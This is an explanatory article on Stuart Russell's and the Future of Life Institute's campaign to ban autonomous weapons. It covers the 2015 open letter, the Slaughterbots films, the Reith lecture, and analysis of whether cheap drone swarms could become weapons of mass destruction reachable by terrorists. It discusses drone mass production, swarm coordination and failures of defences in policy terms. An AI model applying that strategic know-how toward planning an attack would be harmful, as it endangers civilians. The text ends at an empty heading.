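# Slaughterbots and terrorism: Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute on autonomous weapons

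## What did Russell and the Future of Life Institute argue?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2015, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technology, have campaigned for an international ban on such weapons. Other supporters of a ban tend to stress the mistakes a machine might make, or object on principle to letting a machine decide who dies. Russell and the Institute mainly argued that small armed drones that need no pilots would become so cheap and numerous that they would amount to weapons of mass destruction, a term usually used for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological arms. They argued that terrorists would then get hold of these drones.

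Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence with Peter Norvig, which over 1,500 universities use, according to *Stuart Russell*, a short biography from the Bennett School of Public Policy. He had also spent more than a decade working on ways to verify the nuclear test ban treaty. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell's memoir of the campaign, dates his involvement to a February 2013 email in which Human Rights Watch asked him to support a new campaign against "killer robots". The email raised the possibility of a robot attacking children playing with toy guns. Russell came to regard that emphasis on accidents as a strategic mistake because it drew attention away from what he considered the larger danger, a shift of power among states and non-state actors (armed groups or individuals not acting for a government).

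Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In November 2017, ABC7 News, a San Francisco television station, reported that part of the Institute's money came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The Institute organised the 2015 open letter, paid for the first of the two films and produced the second.

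Their main audience was the states that have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members pre-emptively banned blinding lasers in 1995. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) records states' positions when the convention's formal expert group first met, in November 2017. Eighty-six countries took part, and by the end of the week 22 states supported a ban. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of organisations that lobbied for the ban, so the report is partisan, but it dates each state's declaration of support.

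### What makes a weapon autonomous

Russell addressed the Geneva meeting in the spring of 2015, partly to clarify what "autonomy" meant. He compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but the board soon reaches a position nobody has seen before, and the program itself chooses where to move and which enemy pieces to take. Similarly, people send the weapon on a mission, but it picks its target from what its camera sees, which they could not have known at launch. This requires no self-awareness or ill will. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on artificial intelligence and the law of war, gives nearly the same definition.

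Remotely piloted drones differ from autonomous weapons because a person flies them over a video link and chooses the target. Russell also excluded anti-missile defences, which act on their own but fire at missiles, not people. The distinction between piloted and autonomous machines matters a good deal for the claim about terrorism, because the number of pilots limits the number of piloted drones. Even a deadly attack with remotely piloted drones is therefore not an example of what Russell warned about. People easily confuse the two kinds of machine in public discussion because they can look the same from the ground.

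### The written case, 2015 and 2016

Russell later recalled that in 2015 he doubted that arguments from morality and honour would persuade the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest in his talk. He argued that artificial intelligence would make possible lethal machines far smaller and cheaper than a tank or a soldier with a gun. Since nobody would have to supervise each machine, an attacker could send out a million of them together. This would eventually lead to a new kind of weapon of mass destruction that would make every state less secure. He recalled that the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the Americans and the British did not.

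Russell said little about terrorists in the comment he published in *Nature* in May 2015. In surveying a range of opinions, he attributed to "others" the fear that autonomous weapons would let terrorists do catastrophic harm to civilians. His own chief concern was that the technology was heading towards millions of small, agile armed platforms against which people would be defenceless, though he did not say who would launch them.

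Two months later, Russell and his colleagues signed an open letter warning that autonomous weapons would reach terrorists. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence in Australia, announced it on 28 July 2015 at a research conference in Buenos Aires. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that it was meant to "help move the UN talks along". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced the full text, which is a single page. Its reasoning is that if one major military power pushes ahead with the weapons, the others will follow. The signatories expected every significant military power to be able to mass-produce the weapons because, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no costly or scarce raw materials. They expected the weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs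 of tomorrow", and thought it would then be "only a matter of time" before they reached the black market and, through it, terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing.

The letter describes a process that governments start and that ends with terrorists obtaining the weapons. The signatories did not suggest that a terrorist group would develop the weapons itself. They also did not say when terrorists would get them, or how large numbers would leave state arsenals. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". "Meaningful human control" refers to the idea that people must control decisions to use force. Many governments endorse this idea, but none has defined it to general satisfaction.

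The open letter gained signatures over time. On 29 July 2015 Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics and over 11,000 other people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put the figures at 3,037 and more than 17,000 by 15 January 2016. Russell's 2022 memoir gives 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others, and the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) showed a total of 34,378 in May 2026. The researchers who signed could speak with authority on the letter's claim that such machines were feasible "within years, not decades". They had no special authority on black markets or the habits of terrorist groups, so the number of signatures adds little evidence on those subjects.

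In January 2016, Russell made the claim about non-state actors in his own name and gave a reason for it. In *Robots in war*, an essay for the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Russell (2016) asked readers to picture an armed drone with the vision system of a self-driving car and chess software in place of the human controller. He wrote that the main strategic effect of such a machine would come more from its "scalability" than from fighting better than soldiers. A weapon is scalable, in his sense, if launching more of them does more harm without requiring a matching increase in people. A million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers to carry them and something like a whole state to support those soldiers, whereas a million autonomous weapons would need "just a few people to acquire and program them".

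From this he concluded that, like biological weapons, these devices would "tip the balance of power away from legitimate states and towards terrorists", criminal organisations and other non-state actors. The letter uses the Kalashnikov as an example of a weapon so cheap that it turns up everywhere, while the essay uses it as an example of a weapon that does not scale. The two comparisons are compatible, because Russell feared a weapon with the price and spread of a rifle that needed no one to hold it. But his argument also depends on a small group being able to "acquire" a million such weapons. Russell explained why the group could use that many and said little about how it would get them.

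Russell mentioned terrorists again in his reply to the roboticist Ron Arkin, who had suggested that autonomous weapons might spare civilians by obeying the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. Russell thought it inconsistent to believe that the trained soldiers of civilised nations break the rules so often that robots would do better, yet trust dictators and terrorist groups never to set their robots to break them. His reply shows that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war in one army and still be used to break them elsewhere, but it assumes that terrorists have the weapons.

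### Slaughterbots and its sequel

By 2017 Russell thought his warnings about autonomous weapons were not getting through. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he told Crowder (2017) that a very senior US Defense Department official had assured him "with a straight face" at a meeting that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell reasoned that if officials understood the worry this way, a film might work better than another presentation. He wrote a one-page treatment, which the British production company Space Digital turned into a script that kept little of his original. The Institute supplied the money.

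*Slaughterbots*, which lasts just under eight minutes, begins as a product launch. The chief executive of an invented arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. It kills a mannequin on stage. A cargo plane then releases a great mass of the drones, and the executive says, "A $25 million order now buys this, enough to kill half a city." The second half consists of news reports that drones have killed a selected group of senators in the US Capitol and, later, thousands of students at a dozen universities. Some drones blow holes in walls so that others can get in, and this coordination makes them a swarm in the strict sense. The attackers remain unknown. Russell appears at the end to say that "the window to act is closing fast".

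*Slaughterbots* doesn't identify who carried out its massacres, and the plainest statements about terrorists came from the publicity around the film. CNN (2017) reported the researchers' warning that terrorists might one day buy such drones and kill huge numbers of people. The Institute's announcement, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), listed the power the weapons would give terrorists among several worries, along with a lower threshold for war. In the announcement, Walsh went further and called them "weapons of terror". Russell told ABC7 News that the victims of an attack with such weapons might never find out who had carried it out.

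In the interview with Crowder, Russell also limited the claim in a way the film does not convey. He said non-state actors would find it easier over time to make small quantities of autonomous weapons, but someone with only a few dozen drones "may as well" use human pilots, who would do the job better for now. Autonomy, he said, begins to matter with tens of thousands of drones. On this view, a terrorist with a home-made weapon is a lesser problem, and the danger depends on someone having mass-produced the weapon. Russell responded to the executive's boast that nothing can stop the drones by remarking that "he would say that", but added that he knew of no effective countermeasure either.

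Russell showed the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at a side event of the expert group's first meeting. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Many of Russell's colleagues in the field made the opposite mistake and thought the executive's presentation was real. Within days, ABC7 News reported that the film had more than four million views. Wareham credited it with much of the press coverage of the two weeks of meetings, and Russell was pleased that newspapers began to illustrate the subject with stills from the film instead of pictures of the Terminator.

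The film drew attention, but the governments in Geneva agreed only to keep talking. CNN called it a "sensationalistic turn" after years of open letters in academic language. In *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins*, a debate between two academics, Steve Wright answered the charge of scaremongering by pointing out that the necessary technologies, including face recognition, already existed. The most significant critic was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In an article excerpted by CNAS (2017), he wrote that the film "fails miserably" as a substantive argument for a ban.

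The sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out around 1 December 2021, again shortly before a meeting in Geneva. Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* describes its fictional news clips, in which drones and armed robots kill protesters and police, help to rob banks and assassinate scientists. Jones (2021), in the Institute's own *Special Newsletter*, describes the weapons as becoming the tool of choice for "any group" that wants to commit large-scale violence, and Tegmark told Axios that they were "mainly going to be used by civilians on civilians". This goes well beyond the 2015 letter, which was about great powers and came to terrorists last. The Institute also argued that events had answered critics who called the first film unrealistic, because such weapons had since appeared on the battlefield. Military use bears on whether the weapons can work, but it is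 weaker evidence that bank robbers will have them.

The Institute also changed its demand. Following the International Committee of the Red Cross, it now asked for a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This demand was narrower than a ban on all offensive autonomous weapons, since it would not cover a machine that attacked only ships or tanks. It fit Russell's argument better, because the weapon he feared most was small and targeted individuals.

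### The Reith Lecture

Between the two films, Russell gained a much larger platform when the BBC chose him to give its 2021 Reith Lectures, for which it invites a prominent thinker each year. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), a notice from his own research centre, describes him as the first computer scientist in the series. He gave the second of his four lectures, on the future role of AI in warfare, in Manchester on 3 November 2021, and the BBC broadcast it on 8 December.

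Its main point, according to a column on the news site Common Dreams, was that people wrongly take autonomous weapons for science fiction. "You can buy them today," Russell told the audience. His example was the Kargu, a Turkish quadcopter the size of a dinner plate, which its state-owned maker had advertised as capable of autonomous attacks on people. *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary in a socialist magazine, says the biggest drawback, in Russell's view, was that cheap weapons of this kind would eventually be available to "all actors". The Kargu supports part of this claim, because it showed that a company would build and sell a small weapon with autonomous functions. But it was a good deal bigger than the machines in the film, and advertising a weapon to armies does not make it available to terrorists.

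In the conference paper *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Keith Scott of De Montfort University in Leicester objected to the way the BBC had staged the lecture. Scott timed the recording and found that Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, or 73.72 per cent of the programme. Ten audience members asked questions or made comments, and each had less than two minutes. Three of them worked in defence: an air commodore at the Ministry of Defence, the head of the AI laboratory at the ministry's research agency, and a director of Fujitsu's defence business. Together these three had four minutes and 43 seconds, about eight per cent of the programme. Scott argued that the format looked like an exchange of views but in substance left a campaigner with no experience of working with the military as the sole authority. Scott also complained that Russell had passed over the likelier military uses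 of AI, such as supply and planning.

The airtime figures prove less than Scott wanted, because a lecturer normally does most of the talking, as Scott acknowledged, and the BBC gave the subject a further hearing. Salisbury CND's *Reith Lecture* (2021), a notice from a local peace group, lists a companion programme in which two presenters discussed the lecture with Ulrike Franke, a specialist in military technology at the European Council on Foreign Relations. Scott also unfairly attributed to Russell the view that all research in the field must stop. Russell had told Crowder in 2017 that he did not want to ban AI from the military, and he named logistics and missile defence among its proper uses. Scott's complaint is stronger on the military questions. A computer scientist's word is not enough to settle whether armies can shoot down such drones or whether terrorists could run a large attack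 with them, and a minute or two from the floor was too little to test it. Yet Scott did not dispute the claim about terrorists, and the paper calls their use of autonomous weapons "a real threat".

### The argument in six steps

Scharre, as quoted in Mind Matters (2018), had already listed four assumptions that a viewer must accept for the first film to be realistic: governments mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence exists, governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He granted that the technology existed but said these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell defends the last one by pointing to scalability, since the software would do work that a terrorist group lacks the people to do. The case that Russell and the Institute made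 between 2015 and 2021, including this answer and their remedy, runs as follows.

1. The weapon is feasible. Engineers can make a small drone that finds and kills people unaided by combining and miniaturising technologies that already exist, without any scientific breakthrough.
2. Autonomy makes the weapon scalable. Because no drone needs a pilot, a few people can launch thousands or millions, and the deaths rise with the number launched.
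3. Defences fail. The drones are too small, too agile and too many for any known countermeasure to stop most of them.
4. States mass-produce the weapon. Once one major power builds it, its rivals follow, and cheap materials and large orders bring the price down.
5. The weapon leaks to terrorists. Stocks made for armies reach the black market, and groups that could never have manufactured such an arsenal obtain one.
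6. A ban would prevent this. A treaty would not stop every home-made device, but it would keep large quantities off the market, as Russell believes the Chemical Weapons Convention has done for poison gas.

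## Could small autonomous drones be weapons of mass destruction?

Russell's claim that small drones could become weapons of mass destruction rests more on how few people are needed to use them than on their firepower. Each drone in the film is built to kill one person, fewer than a grenade can. But unlike rifles, which each need a soldier, these drones need no pilots, so the number of people a small group could kill depends on how many drones it has.

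In the interview with Crowder, Russell explained this with a comparison from programming. Google can serve a billion customers without employing a billion people because its software contains a loop, an instruction to repeat the same steps for each customer. If Google needs more hardware, it buys more. "It's the same with death," Russell said. When a machine instead of a person decides on each killing, a bigger attack requires only more drones and a bigger number in the program, because extra victims don't take up anyone's time.

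Autonomy reduces the labour of using drones but not of making them, and the comparison gives little attention to what the extra drones would require. Google's loop runs in data centres that took a great deal of money and many people to build. A million drones would likewise need factories, storage, transport and some means of launching them.

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a paper for a US Air Force research centre, Zachary Kallenborn (2020) agreed that human operators are the bottleneck. An operator in combat has to follow many sensor feeds, watch for the enemy and decide when to strike. Kallenborn thought it infeasible to give each attack drone its own operator in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands. Even ordinary drone work is wearing. He cited a 2017 RAND Corporation study in which about a third of the US Air Force operators in a focus group showed signs of burnout.

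In his 2022 memoir, Russell adds a political consequence. Using a nuclear bomb crosses an obvious line, but drone attacks could grow from ten deaths to a thousand, and then to a hundred thousand, without crossing one.

### Checking the figures

In the same memoir, Russell imagined a lethal quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish and wrote that a regular shipping container could hold a million of them. He called the scenario speculative and did not give the container's length. A forty-foot container has an internal volume of about 67 cubic metres, which leaves about 67 cubic centimetres for each drone if nothing is allowed for packing. That is a cube about four centimetres on a side. A twenty-foot container leaves half that volume for each drone.

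According to Russell, quadcopters three centimetres across already existed in 2015. A million bare machines of that size might just fit in a forty-foot container, if machines that small could work as weapons. Russell cited the Turkish Kargu as proof that such weapons were already on sale, but the Kargu is much larger. If each one took up a box 30 centimetres square and 15 deep, the same container would hold about 5,000. Evidence about the drone that armies can buy today therefore does not carry over to the much smaller ones in the million-drone container, or the reverse.

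Russell also argued that the weapon need not be very reliable. A self-driving car must not make mistakes, but a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time would satisfy military standards, and an attacker who worried about failure could send three. If each drone fails 20 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of cases, so at least one succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time. But a closed shutter, a storm or a fault in their shared software would stop all three. If the drones always fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 80 per cent.

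Sending several drones at each person also reduces the number of people who can be targeted. A million drones sent singly against a million people would kill 800,000 at 80 per cent reliability. Sent in threes, they would reach only 333,333 people and kill about 331,000. Sending three makes a particular person's death more likely but lowers the total in a mass attack, so Russell's two figures, the million drones and the near-certain kill, should not be used in the same calculation.

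### Forecasts and what followed

Predictions of when autonomous weapons would be possible differed by decades. Russell recalled that around 2015, Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners said such weapons could be developed "within 20 to 30 years". Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", and Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was probably already achievable in some scenarios. In November 2017 the Russian ambassador estimated 25 or 30 years. A month later Russell told Crowder that a good team could, within months, build a single quadcopter that would enter a building, recognise a particular person's face and hand over a rose. Russell guessed that a miniaturised, armed and mass-produced version would take less than two years if a government ran a wartime crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

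These forecasters had different weapons in mind. The roboticists meant any weapon that could select and attack a target. Russell's two-year forecast was for something like the drone in the film and depended on a crash programme, so the absence of slaughterbots in 2019 does not refute it. The longer forecasts are easier to judge, because the campaigners' range begins in 2035 and the ambassador's in 2042.

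The first widely publicised case came from Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, described how the Tripoli government's forces drove back the troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The Panel wrote that convoys and retreating fighters were hunted down by armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and by other loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, but did not state that any Kargu had attacked a person in that mode. Russell goes further in his memoir, adding the word "autonomously" to his account of Kargus hunting the fighters down.

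*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints an article in which James Vincent of The Verge asked specialists what the passage meant. Kallenborn thought the wording "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and pointed out that the fighting had also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which made it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn also told George Mason University (2021) that nobody knew whether the operators had switched to the autonomous mode. Observers could hardly have known, since a Kargu looks the same in either mode. EurAsian Times reported a denial from Özgür Güleryüz, the head of STM, the drone's state-owned maker, who insisted that an operator presses a button. Libya is good evidence that a weapon with autonomous functions had reached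 a battlefield by 2020, but it does little to show that one had killed anybody unaided.

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, made a stronger claim. He told New Scientist that about two years earlier Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar, set to attack whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the drones sent back no video. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the Ukrainians put the result at "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the technology. Even if his account is accurate, the ten drones found only about three targets, which is far short of one death per drone.

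The best-documented case is the attack on Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. According to Ukrainian officers and forensic experts, people had programmed the drone to go to that gas station, and on arrival it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. They inferred this from the drone's lack of an antenna and from its unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, which held terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

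The evidence, however, comes from one side in the war. Nvidia identified the computers that the reporters had photographed, but these came from two other drones. Meduza (2026), a Russian news site in exile, pointed out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. The drone also missed. It seems to have been searching for an object, and the three people died because they were near it. Still, if the Ukrainian account is right, Russia was using a weapon that picked its own target less than nine years after its ambassador said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

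Coordination has also advanced, at least in demonstrations. STM (2025) released footage of six Kargus that exchanged information in flight, then split up, with three diving at a group of mock personnel and three at a vehicle. STM (2026) announced that 20 Kargus had destroyed targets as a "fully autonomous" swarm in a live-ammunition exercise. The announcement quotes Güleryüz, who had stressed after the Libya report that an operator has to press the button.

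| Case | Size | Target | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* (film) | Fits in a palm | Particular people, by face | Swarm |
| Libya, 2020 | Dinner plate | Convoys and retreating fighters; autonomous use unproven | None reported |
| Ukrainian test, about 2024 | Quadcopter | Anything found in the area | Ten drones, coordination unclear |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Model aeroplane | Probably propane tanks, at a place people chose | About six drones, no radio signals |
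| STM exercise, 2026 | Dinner plate | Exercise targets | Swarm of 20 |

The difference in targets is probably the least reassuring of the three, because software that can learn to recognise a propane tank can also learn to recognise a person. Varenikova (2026), also in the New York Times, reported that some systems in the war could already single out enemy soldiers. Coordination is not a great obstacle either. Kallenborn notes that in January 2017 the US Defense Department flew 103 unarmed micro-drones that made decisions collectively. The real weapons differ most from the imagined one in size. Russell's container needs machines a few centimetres across, and the armed drones in these cases are far larger.

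### Can defences stop them?

An attack with a million drones would kill fewer than a million people if defenses stopped most of them. Scharre called it a "farce" to suggest that people would be helpless. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes at length his argument that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare small drones. He argued that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the tiny drones in the film.

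Russell had considered several countermeasures in the Crowder interview that same month and doubted all of them. A US Navy laser could bring down only one fairly large drone at a time, and had to hold its beam on the target for quite a while. Engineers could probably harden drones against electromagnetic pulses. Friendly drones might fight off hostile ones, but they would have to be stationed almost everywhere an attack might come. Russell said he knew nothing about classified work. In January 2018, Russell, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn published a point-by-point reply to Scharre's article. Scharre responded that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how societies and institutions will react to it (excerpted in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, 2018).

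Scharre and Russell were partly answering different questions about defences. Scharre was right that ordinary materials can stop a very small drone, but Russell doubted that defences could be in enough places at once. Chicken wire over a window protects only the people in the room, and the film's drones blow holes in walls.

Whether a defence is effective depends on the size of the attack. If defenders stop 99 per cent of drones, there is a 94 per cent chance that none gets through in an attack by six. In an attack by a million, 10,000 get through and, at 80 per cent reliability, kill 8,000 people. The interception rate might also fall in a large attack, because guns and interceptors can engage only so many targets at once. A physical barrier has no such limit, so Scharre's example is a better defence than it sounds, at least for buildings.

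Jamming works on a radio-controlled drone by cutting its link to the pilot, but an autonomous drone has no such link. The members of a swarm still have to communicate with one another, and Kallenborn pointed out that defenders could disrupt those communications. Drones launched together without coordination avoid this weakness, but they could not divide up tasks as the film's attackers do.

Libya offers some support to both men, because the success of drone attacks there depended on whether defenders had the right equipment in the right place. The UN Panel of Experts reported that a Turkish electronic warfare system had neutralised Haftar's drones by jamming them. It also reported that Haftar's troops, once they had lost the use of their Russian-made anti-aircraft systems, had "no real protection from remote air attacks".

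Ukraine has since become the main testing ground for defences against drones. According to Varenikova, it first used machine guns, electronic warfare and missiles against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Interceptor drones with human pilots followed in August 2025, and between November 2025 and June 2026 interceptors with AI guidance hit Shahed-type drones dozens of times. Drones now fight drones, as Crowder suggested in 2017 that they might. But a Shahed is a few metres long, much larger than the small drones considered here, and the interception rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

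Smaller drones are harder to detect. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University wrote in Scientific American's *Drone-on-Drone Combat in Ukraine Marks a New Era of Aerial Warfare* that air defences can look for smaller radar signatures, but will then pick up every passing bird. Some countermeasures are also unproven. Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology, described a Ukrainian prototype meant to cut the optical fibres through which pilots steer unjammable drones, but it was unclear whether the device worked. Scharre's rule that every weapon meets a countermeasure is a reasonably good description of what engineers have attempted in Ukraine, but it does not establish that a city could stop most of the palm-sized drones in a very large attack. No one has yet launched such an attack.

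### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

One scholar counted 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" within the US government alone. Some list kinds of weapon, such as nuclear, biological and chemical, which doesn't help classify a new kind. Others use the number of deaths, which would include the airliners used on 11 September 2001. In his paper, Kallenborn therefore identified three features that set the recognised weapons apart: the amount of harm, the moral objection that they cannot spare civilians, and an unusual way of killing, such as disease or radiation.

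Drone swarms lack the third feature, because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. They can have the first, since a large enough swarm would pass any threshold. Kallenborn's example, however, was 10,000 drones each carrying large bombs and missiles, which is closer to an air force than to a box of micro-drones. On the moral test, Kallenborn distinguished swarms whose targets people choose from swarms that choose their own. Software in 2020 could not reliably tell a rifle from a rake, let alone a farmer with a rifle from a soldier. Kallenborn concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction and other swarms are not. Under that classification, the treaties that ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and space would also cover armed, fully autonomous swarms.

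Russell considered it "self-evident" that a weapon is a weapon of mass destruction if one person at a keyboard can use it to kill a million people with a single command. By this standard, the weapon must be able to kill a very large number of people and require very few people to use it. The second condition separates such weapons from the conventional bombers that killed on an enormous scale in Dresden and Tokyo, which needed large air forces behind them.

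Kallenborn and Russell agree on the label for nearly opposite reasons. Kallenborn applied it because autonomous swarms could not tell civilians from soldiers. Russell feared them partly because they could be selective, and imagined a swarm that killed every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group. Better recognition software would weaken Kallenborn's moral argument for the label and make the massacre Russell described easier to carry out. Russell's test would still apply if the software improved, but only to an arsenal that can kill on that scale. In the February 2018 response, Scharre (2018) predicted larger and more autonomous drone attacks by non-state actors, but doubted that they would ever reach a scale at which the term would be reasonable.

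## Could terrorists obtain and use them on a large scale?

States might mass-produce autonomous weapons for their armies and lose some to terrorists through the black market, as the 2015 open letter predicted. Terrorists might also adapt civilian drones themselves, using free software. A war industry can make millions of drones, while a home workshop can make perhaps dozens, so the source largely determines whether terrorists could kill on the scale Russell described.

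Russell worried mainly about military production. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he said engineers could already build a working prototype and that the barrier was mass production. If companies could legally make the weapons in bulk, he argued, lethal swarms might become as easy to obtain as assault rifles. He expected few home-made autonomous weapons, but he did not think they were especially difficult to make. Colleagues who worked on drones thought they could build one "as a class project".

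### What autonomy offers a small group

Russell told Crowder that autonomy matters only at tens of thousands of drones. If so, a cell that built twenty autonomous drones would be doing extra work for an attack that pilots could carry out better. The danger from home workshops would then be piloted drones, which armed groups already have.

This assumes that the group has enough pilots. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) write in *Swarming Terror* that most terrorist cells have only a handful of attackers. They cite an estimate by the engineers Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell that a pilot controlling more than about four drones at once is much less likely to achieve the mission. At four drones each, five people could manage 20, and an attack with 50 would need 13 pilots. A large organisation might train that many, but secrecy would make it hard to use them together. The Strategist's *Terrorists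 are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* says attacks usually involve a single drone because networks that keep their members apart to avoid detection struggle to coordinate several pilots.

Autonomy would therefore help a small cell with only a few dozen drones, far fewer than Russell's figure. *Moving Targets*, a 2025 article in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, notes that the attackers would not have to be at the scene and that one person could in principle launch dozens of drones. Ware (2019), in *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, says that such an attack would also be harder to trace. Dozens of drones are not a weapon of mass destruction, but Russell underrated how much autonomy could help a group that will never have thousands of them.

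### Drones made for armies

In a December 2017 article that CNAS excerpted, Scharre called *Slaughterbots*, in which lethal micro-drones quickly fall into terrorists' hands, "very much science fiction". He did not believe that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction. His objections are also relevant to the open letter, in which states also build the weapons first.

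No government has openly built drones for that purpose. But the war in Ukraine has shown that governments will buy small armed drones in huge numbers for ordinary military reasons. According to *Moving Targets*, Ukraine aimed to buy 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, which pilots fly using goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. A basic model typically costs less than $500 to assemble. Russia, meanwhile, was launching thousands of the much larger Shahed drones a month, at perhaps $35,000 each.

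If each drone cost $500, the $25 million order in *Slaughterbots* would buy 50,000 drones, and a million drones would cost $500 million. The richest armed groups could probably afford the $25 million order, but very few could afford a million drones.

Most of these drones still need a pilot and are far bigger than the ones in the film, but autonomy is becoming cheap to add. Equipment that keeps a drone on its target after the radio link fails costs a few hundred dollars, and *Moving Targets* reports that some manufacturers already make systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. An army that bought such systems to get round jamming could end up with autonomous weapons in bulk, so mass production does not require an intent to commit a massacre, the motive that Scharre found implausible.

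Scharre also rejected the assumption that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists. The size of wartime orders makes his confidence harder to share. If one per cent of Ukraine's 4.5 million drones went missing, the 45,000 lost would be enough to reach the numbers at which Russell thought autonomy mattered. But armies at war use up one-way drones quickly, so there may be few large stocks to steal from until the fighting ends. No terrorist group is publicly known to have obtained thousands of military drones through the black market.

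The better-documented transfers were deliberate. *On the Horizon*, a March 2025 article in the same journal, notes that Iranian officials have openly acknowledged sharing drone technology with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Hezbollah flew a drone into Israeli airspace in 2004, more than a decade before the open letter, and launched at least three during its 2006 war with Israel, which shot all of them down. The letter's account of the black market doesn't cover states that arm their allies on purpose, and neither does Scharre's confidence in governments to guard their weapons.

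Sponsors do have reasons to limit what they give terrorist groups. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that sponsors generally prefer limited actions they can deny. A group that received advanced AI might also develop abilities its sponsor had not foreseen or did not want. Both reasons apply more strongly to supplying 50,000 autonomous drones than to supplying 50.

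Scharre still doubted whether terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. Russell answered that software would do the coordinating. Kallenborn and colleagues caution that drones that coordinate with one another take much more technical skill than ordinary ones. This is a serious obstacle for a group building its own swarm, but less so for one that obtains a finished military swarm, because the software would come with the weapons.

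Terrorists would still have to hide ten thousand drones from the police and move them into position, which software would not do for them. Byman and Subrahmanian similarly argue that AI in general does not replace the trust, money, secrecy and experience that advanced operations require. Islamic State had some of these advantages when it held territory in Iraq and Syria. *On the Horizon* describes the group's centralised drone programme, which had standardised munitions, a supply network that used legitimate businesses as fronts, and largely uncontested ground on which to experiment. A cell in a Western city has nothing comparable, so if a non-state group ever launches thousands of drones, it will more likely do so in a war zone where it already holds ground than at universities and the Capitol, as in the film.

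### Drones that groups adapt themselves

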